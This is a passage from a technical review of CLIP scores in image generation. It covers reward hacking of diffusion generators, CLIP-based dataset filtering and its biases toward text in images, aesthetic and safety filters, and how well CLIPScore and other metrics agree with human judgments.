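| Aesthetics predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Multimodal language model | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS did no better than chance, and the aesthetics predictor did somewhat worse. The other two usually gave both pictures the same score. CLIP-based rewards therefore fail here, but so do rewards that work differently, since a detector can find a tennis racket but miss its bent handle.

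### Limiting drift and combining rewards

A common remedy is to penalise the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty usually uses the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In their 2026 experiments with Stable Diffusion, Liang and colleagues found that the penalty made the reward rise more slowly. However, runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking when compared at about the same reward, which suggests that the penalty mainly delays hacking.

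The choice of what to limit matters too. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, studied methods that leave the generator's weights alone and optimise the noise it starts from. An earlier method called DNO limits how far the noise can move. Optimised for the aesthetics predictor with a prompt asking for a fly, it produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. Zhai and colleagues showed that a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture, so keeping the noise close to its original value doesn't keep the picture close. MIRA limits the change in the distribution of images instead:

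$$\mathcal L(z)=-r(x_0,c)+\beta\,d_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(x_0\mid z,c)\,\Vert\,p(x_0\mid z_0,c)\,\big]$$

Here z is the optimised noise, z₀ is the original noise, and β sets how heavily to penalise the difference. Nobody can compute this divergence exactly for images, so the method estimates it from the diffusion model's predictions.

In a study, people preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's 80.3% of the time. MIRA's pictures had lower aesthetic scores, so the study didn't compare the methods at equal reward and doesn't contradict Liang and colleagues. MIRA's protection appears to work partly by giving up some reward.

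Zhai and colleagues also rewarded pictures for being dark. DNO made them almost completely black, and the white cat in one prompt disappeared. These pictures scored well because they really were dark, not because DNO had exploited a flaw in the measure. The reward left out everything else people wanted, so a more accurate measure of darkness wouldn't help.

Adding a second reward deals with that problem more directly. Liang and colleagues trained one generator on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right arrangement. The generator drew the objects but simplified or dropped the backgrounds. Adding HPS brought back richer scenes. In another experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached a CLIP score of 0.290 when trained on CLIP, HPS and GenEval together, compared with 0.343 when trained on CLIP alone. Combining rewards delayed the hacking but did not prevent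 it, and Liang and colleagues still recommend stopping training early.

Ba and colleagues think a deeper problem is that the highest score a faithful picture can reach varies by prompt. It might be 0.30 for one prompt and 0.38 for another. Training that aims at 0.38 for both will keep pushing the first score up even when the picture can't be made more faithful. They criticise losses of the form C − R, where C is a fixed target and R is the reward. C drops out of the gradient because it is constant, so the more basic problem with such a loss is that it has no stopping point suited to each prompt.

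One method generates several candidates for every prompt and keeps those that no other candidate beats on every reward. It then trains the generator to bring its weaker images closer to the scores of these candidates, which are achievable because the generator produced them itself. A separate vision-language model checks for early signs of collapse, removes the reward responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. People preferred the results to those of other methods nearly 80% of the time.

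A more specific remedy is to add a reward for what the existing scores miss. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward, which asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic distortions, and used software to refine the question. It scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. When they added it to HPS during training, realism on the WISE benchmark rose from 0.452 to 0.576, while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.612 to 0.547.

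The untrained generator scored only 0.355 for realism on the same benchmark, so training on HPS alone improved average realism even though it also produced saturated colours and distorted bodies. The average can rise while a minority of pictures get worse, so anyone choosing when to stop training would need to look at the worst pictures as well as the mean.

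## What does filtering data and outputs with CLIP keep and discard?

Filtering by CLIP score only keeps pictures that already score well, whereas optimising a generator against the score changes its pictures until they do. Filtering can still favour the same flaws as optimisation.

### How a threshold works

Most web captions come from alt text, the descriptions that websites attach to images for people who use screen readers. Many are useless. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, cite a survey of popular home pages in which 10.9% of the images with alt text had descriptions such as "blank". A CLIP filter therefore keeps an image I and its caption t only if their CLIP score reaches a threshold θ:

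$$s(I,t)\ge\theta$$

LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, used a CLIP similarity threshold of 0.28 for LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. For LAION-5B as a whole, CLIP filtering cut about 50 billion pairs to 5 billion. DataComp is a benchmark in which researchers compete to pick the best training data from a fixed pool. Its standard CLIP filter keeps the top 30% of pairs, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.281 with ViT-B/32 but 0.243 with ViT-L/14.

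Suppose v is the part of the score that comes from what the image depicts, r is the part from writing that matches the caption, and b is everything else. A pair passes if

$$v\ge\theta-b-r$$

so matching words in the image lower the visual match it needs. A book cover whose caption is its title could pass with almost no visual match.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 web image-text pairs, 150 have words from the caption printed in the image. If the filter keeps 20% of those and 8% of the rest, 30 and 68 pairs remain, so the share with caption words in the image roughly doubles, from 15% to 31%.

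### Captions that repeat the writing in the picture

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION-2B and found writing in 54.6% of the images. In about 664 million pairs, a third of the total, the caption contained at least one word written in the image. They call these captions "parrot captions".

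One shared word is a loose criterion, since the procedure doesn't exclude words like "the", but the overlap is often larger. On average, 15% of a caption's words appeared in the image, or 30% when the count allowed for misread letters.

These counts don't show that the filter is responsible, because the web is full of book covers and adverts. CC12M, a dataset built with fixed rules instead of CLIP, offers a rough comparison. 37% of its images contained writing, and 6% of its caption words appeared in the image. CC12M's rules differ from LAION's in other ways, so CLIP may not account for the whole difference.

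Lin and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the writing from images and scoring them again with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. They filled in the text areas using the surrounding pixels. As a control, they filled in areas shaped like the text in other images.

| Images | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Without writing | 0.3223 |
| With writing, unaltered | 0.3358 |
| With writing, random areas removed | 0.3260 |
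| With writing, all of it removed | 0.2974 |
| With writing, only words from the caption removed | 0.2993 |

Removing the text lowered the mean score by 0.038, compared with 0.010 for removing the random areas. The difference of nearly 0.03 is large for a filter with a threshold of 0.28. Removing only the words that appear in the caption had almost the same effect as removing all the text, as predicted.

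All these pairs had passed the filter with their writing in place, so the average effect may be smaller on unfiltered web images. Some images scored higher without their writing, which suggests the writing had been a distraction.

### What models learn from these captions

Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on subsets of LAION-2B. A ResNet-50 trained on 12 million pairs reached 36.0% accuracy on ImageNet when the pairs were chosen at random, 40.9% when none of the images contained writing, and 12.9% when all of them did.

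The harm comes mostly from captions that repeat the writing in the image. When the images contained writing but the captions didn't repeat it, accuracy was 34.9%, close to the result for the random subset. When at least 30% of each caption's words appeared in the image, accuracy was 5.5%. A model can match such pairs by reading the words in the image, without learning much about what things look like.

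They also sorted pairs by how much the score fell when they removed the writing. These results are for a ResNet-50 trained on 3 million pairs:

| Fall in score without the writing | Mean CLIP score of the subset | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the score rose) | 0.319 | 18.1% |
| 0 or more | 0.339 | 12.6% |
| 0.1 or more | 0.351 | 4.1% |
| 0.2 or more | 0.360 | 1.7% |
| 0.3 or more | 0.376 | 0.9% |

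The subset with the highest CLIP scores was the worst training data. Lin and colleagues chose these subsets for their dependence on writing, so this doesn't mean that high scores are bad in general.

Parrot captions help with some tasks. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, on 3 million pairs. Training only on images that contain writing raised its accuracy from 15.4% to 19.1% on questions that require reading, but its success at finding the right COCO photograph for a caption fell from 48.9% to 42.9%.

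### Does each CLIP model teach the next one to read?

OpenAI's CLIP can recognise text in images, so it gives higher scores to image-caption pairs whose captions repeat that text. The next model trains on those pairs and learns to recognise text too. If someone then filters data with that model, it will favour the same kind of pair.

Lin and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing pictures of single words with the same words as text. The average score was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B. They conclude that OpenCLIP has the stronger bias towards writing.

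That comparison is weak evidence, because scores from different models aren't on the same scale. In the sticky-note benchmark, a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B was also much better than OpenAI's at ignoring the handwritten word. Stronger evidence for the loop comes from the same benchmark, where training on CLIP-filtered pairs made models more vulnerable to misleading words.

So a CLIP filter can pass its weakness on to models trained on the data it keeps, but it isn't clear that each generation reads text in images more than the last. Models can also learn to read without filtered data. One trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered DataComp pairs scored 0.338 on the word pictures.

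### Hiding the text before scoring

If text in an image inflates its CLIP score, one remedy is to cover the text before scoring. *T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) detects the text in each image, fills it with the average colour of the surrounding pixels and computes the CLIP score of the covered image with the original caption. It discards the pairs with low scores and uses the original versions of the rest for training. Covering the text removes r from the sum, so the score depends mainly on what the image depicts.

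They first sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand. The table shows how many of each kind their filter kept. The last column is for an earlier method, text matching, which discards an image if five consecutive characters of the text visible in it also appear in the caption.

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs | Kept by T-MARS | Kept by text matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture, which has no writing | 46.7% | 67% | 99% |
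| The picture, but not its writing | 9.8% | 71% | 89% |
| Both the picture and its writing | 19.1% | 48% | 22% |
| Only the writing | 20.7% | 7% | 8% |
| Nothing | 3.7% | 29% | 100% |

T-MARS removes nearly all the images that match their captions only through the text they contain, but it also removes a third of the ordinary images that contain no text. Those images have no text to mask, so the loss must come from the score threshold, because CLIP gives many well-matched pairs low scores.

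The best test of the idea used 64 million LAION pairs that had already passed LAION's own filter. A ResNet-50 trained on all of them reached 26.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Training on only the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores lowered accuracy to 25.7%, while training on the half that scored highest with the text in the images covered raised it to 32.5%. The models trained for equally long, so the gap between the two halves came from covering the text.

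On raw web data, an ordinary CLIP filter still works much better than no filter. With DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 27.3%. Maini and colleagues reached 33.0% with T-MARS alone, and 33.8% when they kept only pairs that also passed a filter for removing mismatched captions.

In a controlled experiment, researchers added different kinds of image-caption pairs to a small training set. Images that matched their captions only through the text they contained did about as much harm as mismatched images. Images whose visual content matched the caption helped by similar amounts, whether the text in them matched the caption, was unrelated or was absent. This is a reason to keep images that have relevant visual content as well as matching text, such as a photo of a wine bottle with "vintage" on its label.

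T-MARS has to run a text detector and then CLIP on every image in the pool, but it doesn't need to read the text. Reading the text would take about ten times as much computation as covering it.

### Removing every image with text

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, took a simpler approach. About 40% of their 1.1 billion training images contained text. They trained one ViT-B/16 without those images and another with the text blurred, for the same number of steps. To test the models, they wrote the name of an easily confused class on each ImageNet validation image.

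| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet with misleading words |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion original pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.7 billion random pairs | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| 1.1 billion pairs, text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| 0.7 billion pairs without text | 70.8% | 68.8% |

The misleading words lowered the model's score by only two points when its training images contained no text. Blurring the text was much less effective, perhaps because the captions still described words that were no longer legible.

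However, the model may not learn to read text in images. Cao and colleagues accept this and suggest using separate software for reading. The gain on ordinary images shrank to 0.3 points with the larger ViT-L/14, but the protection against misleading words remained.

Discarding so many images is easier with a larger dataset. Lin and colleagues also removed every LAION-2B image with detected text, along with low-scoring pairs and duplicates, and trained on the remaining 107 million pairs. The average score for pictures of words fell to 0.163. But ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's CLIP, which trained on almost four times as many pairs.

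### Which people and places get through

CLIP filters also change who appears in a dataset. Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's standard filter to 12.8 million image-text pairs. In a sample, 35.5% of the captions were in English. The filter kept 48% of the pairs with English captions, compared with 30% of all pairs, which would raise the English share to about 57%.

Image-text pairs passed the CLIP filter less often if they came from non-Western country domains or had captions that mentioned LGBTQ+ identities. Software that infers gender from faces counted 42% more images of men than of women before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Among people under 20, however, images of girls were more common than images of boys and passed more often.

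The language result fits Goh and colleagues' finding that CLIP's image encoder can barely read non-Latin scripts. But the text encoder was also trained mainly on English, and that alone could produce low scores. Some differences may arise because some websites have better alt text than others. Hong and colleagues therefore don't claim that CLIP penalises a group in every case.

This matters more as datasets grow. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found that increasing the training data to 100 billion examples helped little on common Western-centred benchmarks but more on tests of cultural diversity. They warn that filtering with CLIP may make the data less culturally diverse.

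### Data selection in 2025 and 2026

CLIP scores are still used, though often as a baseline or as one signal among several. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) had an AI agent design its own filters and compared them with DataComp's filter that keeps the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score. Dead links left only 8.77 million of the pool's 12.8 million pairs recoverable, so results on this benchmark from different years aren't strictly comparable.

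Some newer filters are trained to judge quality. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) got its best average on DataComp by combining its classifier's selection with that of DFN, a filter made by training CLIP further. *Trust the Model* (2025) uses a small vision-language model to rate each pair from 1 to 10, and checks the ratings by showing that higher-rated pairs also have higher CLIP scores. This check can't show whether the model avoids CLIP's bias toward parrot captions, because a model with the same bias would also pass.

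*HQ-CLIP* (2025) rewrites captions with a vision-language model instead of discarding pairs. Training on 150 million of the resulting pairs gave slightly better image retrieval on COCO than training on DFN's 2 billion (52.5% against 51.9%).

*What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) points out that many filters give each image-caption pair a single score, which doesn't show which phrases in the caption match the image. Its method replaces individual phrases and uses the results to choose the data. This might catch a caption that matches only through a brand name, but the method would still need a way to tell whether the image shows a thing or just its written name.

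The threshold also determines whether a filter removes anything. *SD-MAR* (2026) used CLIP to check generated image pairs with a threshold equivalent to 0.15. This filter removed 6 of 2,074 pairs in one set and none of the 3,927 in two others.

### Aesthetic scores

Developers also use the LAION aesthetics predictor, a linear model on CLIP embeddings, to choose training data and to grade generated pictures. Its score is a weighted sum:

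$$a(I)=\left\langle w,\frac{M_{\text{image}}(I)}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert}\right\rangle+b$$

The learned vector w takes the place of a text embedding, and b is a constant. One could therefore split an aesthetic score among attention heads in the same way as a CLIP score, to see whether it depends on colour, place or writing.

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examined which images score well. A common cutoff score is 6.5, which keeps about 625,000 of the 1.2 billion images in the LAION-Aesthetics dataset. Images whose captions mention women are over-represented among those kept, while images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people are under-represented.

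They also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but no African, Islamic or Egyptian art. Some of this may be because flat pictures score higher than photographs of objects. But in a collection of paintings, 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted city streets, reached 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso.

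The ratings used to train the predictor could explain much of this. About 60% of the training images came from an English-language photography competition site, and most of the rest were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts. LAION's founder chose the mix of datasets based on his own taste. Taylor and colleagues didn't test whether CLIP's embedding adds its own bias.

Aesthetic filters can work against CLIP thresholds when images contain writing. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) sorted 39 million images by aesthetic score and found dull images with a lot of text among the lowest-scoring. A dataset builder who applies both filters may remove some of the posters and adverts that tend to pass the CLIP threshold.

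### Safety filters

Some safety filters compare a finished image's embedding with a fixed set of vectors, one for each unwanted concept. If c with index k is the vector for concept k and θ with the same index is its threshold, the filter blocks the image when

$$\max_k\big[\cos(M_{\text{image}}(I),c_k)-\theta_k\big]>0$$

The filter is fast because its vectors never change and each comparison is one dot product. But the embedding combines depicted things, written words and associations, and the similarity score doesn't show which of them produced a match. The filter could block a poster against violence because the word "violence" is on it. Biased associations like those Goh and colleagues found in single neurons could also cause more false alarms for some groups of people than for others.

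The filter can also miss things because it covers only the concepts on its list, and one vector may not represent a broad category such as violence well. Gentile and colleagues tried to remove unsafe directions from CLIP, but this barely changed what it retrieved, which also suggests that such directions may not fully represent unsafe content.

These error predictions are mostly untested. Hong and colleagues found that many images from sexually explicit websites remained in DataComp's pool after safety filtering and CLIP filtering. This is only indirect evidence about fixed concept vectors, because DataComp's safety step used several trained classifiers. The CLIP threshold was unlikely to remove images that the classifiers missed, because an explicit image with an accurate caption matches that caption well.

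## What does CLIPScore measure when it ranks generated images?

Researchers often use CLIPScore to rank image generators, although Hessel and colleagues designed it for grading captions. Filtering only requires checking whether an image scores above a threshold, but ranking requires comparing the generators' average scores, which may be close together.

The formula multiplies the CLIP score by 2.5 and sets negative values to zero:

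$$\text{CLIPScore}(I,t)=2.5\cdot\max\big(s(I,t),\,0\big)$$

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings by 2.5, so a similarity of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75. The multiplication stretches the usual range, roughly 0 to 0.4, to about 0 to 1 and doesn't affect rankings.

A generator's result is its average CLIPScore over all its images. Suppose generator A's images for two prompts have cosine similarities of 0.36 and 0.22 with their prompts, while generator B's both have 0.30. CLIPScore multiplies these by 2.5, so A gets 0.90 and 0.55, which average 0.725. B averages 0.75 and ranks higher, even though A made the highest-scoring image of the four. The averages don't show that A did well on one prompt and badly on the other.

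Hessel and colleagues used ViT-B/32 and put "A photo depicts" in front of each caption, which slightly improved agreement with human judgments. That prefix suits captions of photographs better than a prompt for an oil painting. Later researchers have used other encoders, so two published CLIPScores may not be on the same scale.

### What the caption tests established

Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore against people's judgments of captions. In one collection, experts had given about 17,000 ratings on a scale from 1 ("unrelated to the image") to 4 (no errors). CLIPScore's rank correlation with these ratings (Kendall's tau) was 0.512. The best of the five standard metrics, SPICE, reached 0.449, even though it could compare each caption with several that people had written for the same image.

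Another test used 32,000 photographs, each with a correct caption and a copy of that caption with one thing wrong, such as "bicycle" instead of "motorcycle". CLIPScore preferred the correct caption 87.2% of the time. People get about 92% on a slightly different version of the task. To check that CLIP hadn't just memorised its test images, the researchers also used 250 of their own unpublished photographs. CLIPScore picked the caption that most raters preferred in 86% of cases.

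In a collection of caption pairs, CLIPScore agreed with people 99.3% of the time when one caption was wrong for the image, but only 56.5% of the time when both were correct and written by people. Guessing would give 50%, and metrics that used human-written captions reached only about 60 to 65% on the same pairs. The raters saw another caption instead of the image, so their preferences between two correct captions may be weak evidence about the image.

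CLIPScore is also less reliable for text that a picture can't confirm. On news captions, it agreed with human judgments 65% of the time, against 93% for METEOR, a metric that compares captions with each other. For a picture of a room, it scored "The dining room at Elle Decor" higher than a caption naming the organisation that had arranged a tour of the home. Hessel and colleagues advise against using CLIPScore for such captions.

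Grading image generators reverses the task of grading captions, because the text stays the same and the images differ. CLIP is trained to match text to images as well as images to text, so this use isn't unreasonable. But most of the images in these tests were real photographs, and the mistakes were in the captions, so the tests don't show how the score responds to a hand with six fingers. And if several good generators all draw roughly what the prompt asks for, choosing between their images is more like choosing between two correct captions than spotting a wrong one.

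### Scrambling the words in a figure

CLIP-style encoders can recognize text in images, so a generator should be able to raise its CLIPScore by copying words from the prompt into the picture. The clearest test of this is in *TIKZERO* (Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues, 2025), which compares systems that draw scientific figures from captions. Each system produces a figure by writing a program in TikZ, a language for diagrams.

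One system, AutomaTikZ v2, receives the caption as text. TikZero turns the caption into synthetic image patch vectors and passes only those to the part that writes the program, so it has much less opportunity to copy the caption's wording. AutomaTikZ v2 had the higher CLIPScore, and Belouadi and colleagues suspected that copied words were the reason.

They applied ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, to all the visible text in the figures, and recalculated the scores. "Graph", for example, becomes "Tencu". The table gives scores multiplied by 100. TikZero appears twice because the researchers trained it with two losses. TikZero+ also receives the caption as text.

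| System | Original text | After ROT13 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 13.3 | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder (32B) | 24.9 | 12.2 | 48.9% |
| TikZero+ | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47.5% |
| AutomaTikZ v2 | 15.8 | 8.0 | 50.8% |
| Idefics 3 (8B) | 14.3 | 4.9 | 33.9% |
| TikZero (squared error) | 10.6 | 8.2 | 77.8% |
| TikZero (cosine) | 10.1 | 7.2 | 71.9% |

AutomaTikZ v2 falls from more than five points above both versions of TikZero to between them. The chatbot Idefics 3 drops even further, from well above TikZero to well below it. So the original ranking of these systems depended largely on legible words in the images.

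GPT-4o loses more than half its score but still comes first. Belouadi and colleagues suggest that it may inflate its score by copying captions too much. But the human-made figures in the test set kept only 50.8% of their score, so a large loss is normal for a good scientific diagram, which is supposed to contain labels.

ROT13 is a good choice because it keeps the figure's writing in the same places, in the same font and with the same number of letters. Covering the text would have changed all of that. But as well as removing words copied from the caption, the cipher makes useful labels meaningless, including ones that aren't in the caption, such as "temperature" on the axis of a weather chart. Materzyńska and colleagues showed that CLIP can read random strings, so nonsense such as "tencu" could also pull the embedding away from the caption and lower the score further. Replacing the labels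 with ordinary but irrelevant words would help to separate these effects. The enciphered letters also have different widths, which could shift parts of a diagram slightly.

The experiment used SigLIP's encoders instead of the original CLIP's. SigLIP models were less affected by sticky notes, so the original CLIP might lose even more, but the experiment didn't test this.

Belouadi and colleagues also asked people which of four systems' figures matched each caption best and which matched it worst. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4o averaged 0.40, TikZero+ 0.03, AutomaTikZ v2 −0.18 and TikZero −0.25. The original CLIPScore ranked the systems in the same order but exaggerated the gap between the last two. It put AutomaTikZ v2 about 50% ahead of TikZero, while people saw only a small difference. When people compared the figures with the original figure instead of the caption, they clearly preferred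 TikZero's (−0.02 against −0.26 for AutomaTikZ v2).

### The right colours on the wrong objects

CLIPScore can also miss errors in how the words of a prompt relate to each other. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues gave CLIP and similar models an image and two captions containing the same words in different roles, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The models often did little better than guessing at which caption was right. They behaved as if each caption were a "bag of words", which records the words that occur but not how they fit together. The paper argues that contrastive training allows this because a model can usually find the right caption in a batch without using word order.

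The test with "bicycle" and "motorcycle" couldn't have revealed this problem. Swapping a noun changes which words are in the caption, so a model that treats captions as bags of words can still distinguish the two versions.

*Visual question answering based evaluation metrics for text-to-image generation* (Miyamoto, Morita and Zhou, 2024) gives six examples in which CLIPScore is higher for a caption with one wrong colour than for the correct caption. A picture of a boy swinging a blue baseball bat scored 0.759 with the correct caption and 0.812 when the caption said "green" instead of "blue". A picture of a bird with red wings and a yellow bill scored 0.729 with the correct caption and 0.742 with "red bill".

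In the second example, red is in the picture, but not on the bill. Similarly, a bird with white wings and an orange bill scored higher for "white bill". A scorer that raises the score for a colour anywhere in the image would make these mistakes. But the researchers chose the examples and don't say how many others they tried, and in three of the six the two scores differ by 0.003 or less.

*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (2025) argues that CLIP does encode which attribute belongs to which object. Linear classifiers recover this information from the image embedding and from the text embedding separately, but the cosine between the two embeddings doesn't reflect it.

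Suppose, for example, that the first number in each embedding records whether red, blue, a cube and a ball are all present. The image encoder uses the second number to record which object is red, but the text encoder uses the third.

| | Red cube, blue ball | Blue cube, red ball |
|---|---|---|
| Image embedding | (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Text embedding | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1) |

Every image has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with every text, so the score doesn't distinguish the scenes, although the embeddings from each encoder do. If we move the third number of each text embedding into second place, the correct pairs score 1 and the incorrect pairs score 0. The 2025 paper reports that a learned linear transformation of the text embeddings recovers much of this missing ability in real CLIP models.

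If this reply is right, the problem lies in how the two embeddings line up rather than in any particular neuron or attention head, and the metric could be repaired without retraining the encoders. CLIPScore as people use it now would still have the problem, because its formula is the plain cosine.

### Counting and extra detail

CLIPScore is a poor measure of whether an image contains the right number of things. Kasaei and colleagues compared twelve metrics with human scores for generated images. On prompts about numbers, CLIPScore had the lowest correlation with human scores, 0.22, among the ten metrics that take the prompt into account. This is consistent with zero-shot CLIP's poor counting. The counting head that Gandelsman and colleagues found is an obvious possible cause, but Kasaei and colleagues didn't look inside the encoder.

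A more surprising claim is that CLIPScore punishes pictures for being too good. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that a short prompt can't cover everything in a rich image, and that the score falls as the image gains details the prompt leaves out. They write the score roughly as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t)\approx\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

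where I(t) is the information in the text, I(v) is the information in the image, and I(v;t) is the information they share. Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and the image shows all of them. If the image contains 9 units in total, the formula gives 4/√36, or about 0.67. If a more detailed image contains 16 units, it gives 4/√64 = 0.5, even though the image still shows everything in the prompt.

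The formula is an analogy, because CLIP computes an angle between two vectors and doesn't measure information in this sense. Ba and colleagues also don't trace the effect to any part of the encoder.

Their own results are also milder than the claim. They compared images that people had preferred in an earlier study with new images that recent generators had made from longer, more detailed versions of the prompts. CLIP scored the new image higher 52.8% of the time. If it consistently penalised detail, that figure should be well below 50%. PickScore, which they say has the same flaw, scored the new image higher 75.4% of the time.

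It's also unclear whether people would always prefer the new images. The researchers seem to have ranked them best by default, without collecting ratings for each comparison. The models they trained on this ranking reproduced it with 100% accuracy, which is very rare with human preferences and suggests that some cue identifies the new images, perhaps the newer generators' style. The safer conclusion is that extra detail barely raises an image's CLIPScore. If the prompt is "a cat" and people prefer the cat with beautifully drawn fur, CLIPScore does little to predict that preference.

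### Which metrics agree with people?

Most alternatives to CLIPScore belong to one of three groups. Preference models such as PickScore, HPS and ImageReward are trained on people's choices between generated images. Question-based metrics use a model that answers questions about images. TIFA turns the prompt into several questions with expected answers, while VQAScore uses yes-or-no questions. Methods in the third group give a general vision-language model the prompt and the images and ask it to judge.

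The table shows how well some of these metrics correlated with human scores in Kasaei and colleagues' study. A correlation of 1 would mean that a metric ranked the images as people did. The last column is the plain average over all eight prompt categories in the benchmark.

| Metric | Colour | Position (2D) | Counting | Complex prompts | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
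| PickScore | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| HPS | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| TIFA | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| ImageReward | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| VQAScore | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

CLIPScore wasn't among the top three metrics in any category. The gap was largest for colour, where a metric that uses separate questions about each object and its attributes reached 0.77. PickScore and HPS, which both started as CLIP models, did no better than CLIPScore on colour. This would be consistent with preference training not fixing the problem of matching attributes to objects, but the study didn't test that explanation.

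The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and methods of the same period. These generators often left out objects or mixed up colours, so the images had many large errors to find.

*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder comparison on MMRB2, a 2025 benchmark in which a metric has to predict which of two images people preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

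| Judge | Agreement with people on MMRB2 |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 52.6% |
| ImageReward | 53.0% |
| HPSv2 | 54.6% |
| PickScore | 57.4% |
| HPSv3 | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, comparing both images | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, comparing both images | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, comparing both images | 70.8% |

CLIPScore's rankings of generated images match people's preferences at rates close to chance. The two agreed 60.8% of the time on PickScore's test set and 48.6% of the time on HPSv3's.

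ImageReward ranks near the top of the first table and near the bottom of the second, while PickScore ranks higher in the second than in the first. Kasaei and colleagues used ratings of whether an image shows what the prompt describes, while MMRB2 uses people's preferences between images, which can also depend on beauty or realism. The best replacement for CLIPScore therefore depends on what a researcher wants to measure. VQAScore is a good choice for testing whether a generator follows instructions, but a strong vision-language model is better for predicting which images people will prefer.

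How often the vision-language model agrees with people also depends on how it is asked. When Gemini 3 Flash rated each image separately, it agreed with people only 36.6% of the time, because it often gave both images the same rating and a tie counted as a failure. Counting each tie as half right raises this to 62.1%. To address this, Kao and colleagues gave the model a list of yes-or-no criteria and added up its probabilities of "yes", with weights learned from 256 human comparisons. This method agreed with people 71.4% of the time, slightly more often than showing the model both images at once. The criteria also let people see why an image lost, which a single CLIPScore doesn't.

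### Do the alternatives trust written words too?

Neither comparison changes the words in the pictures, so neither shows whether the better metrics are harder to fool with writing. There is some indirect evidence. PickScore and HPS probably inherited CLIP's ability to read, and nothing in their preference training obviously teaches them to ignore a prompt copied into the picture. People might even like pictures with neat, relevant lettering.

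The reliability of question-based metrics depends on the model that answers the questions. If the question is "Is there a dragon?" and the picture shows a pub called The Dragon, the model could wrongly answer yes. LLaVA made a similar mistake with images from Black and colleagues' generator, which wrote numbers instead of drawing the right number of animals.

Stronger models are probably less easily misled by text in an image. The sticky notes hardly affected GPT-4o, but in that test the word contradicted the object. A generated picture that contains words from its own prompt is a subtler case, because the words match the text the judge scores it against. Repeating the ROT13 experiment on the same figures with VQAScore, PickScore and a recent vision-language model would be an easy and useful test.

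### Would a scorer that can't read do better?

For a prompt like "a dragon above a castle", a scorer that ignored writing in the image should rank pictures more fairly, because the written word "dragon" would not count as a dragon. Such a scorer could be built by switching off the attention heads that carry information about writing to the class token, or by covering the text before scoring, as Maini and colleagues did when filtering training data.

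Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia (2024), in *Scendi Score*, offer a third way, which subtracts a text from the finished image embedding:

$$M'(I\mid t)=M_{\text{image}}(I)-\Gamma\,M_{\text{text}}(t)$$

The matrix Γ, computed from a collection of image-text pairs, gives the best linear prediction of an image's embedding from its text's embedding. Subtracting this prediction from the image's embedding leaves the part that the text doesn't account for.

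In one experiment, researchers wrote a random class name on each picture from ten ImageNet classes and grouped the pictures by their CLIP embeddings. The groups followed the written words. After the researchers subtracted phrases such as "text reading 'cassette player' on top of image" from the embeddings, the groups followed what the pictures showed. This is encouraging, but the demonstration uses only a few groups of pictures and gives no accuracy figure. The method also requires knowing which word is in the image, though text-recognition software could supply that.

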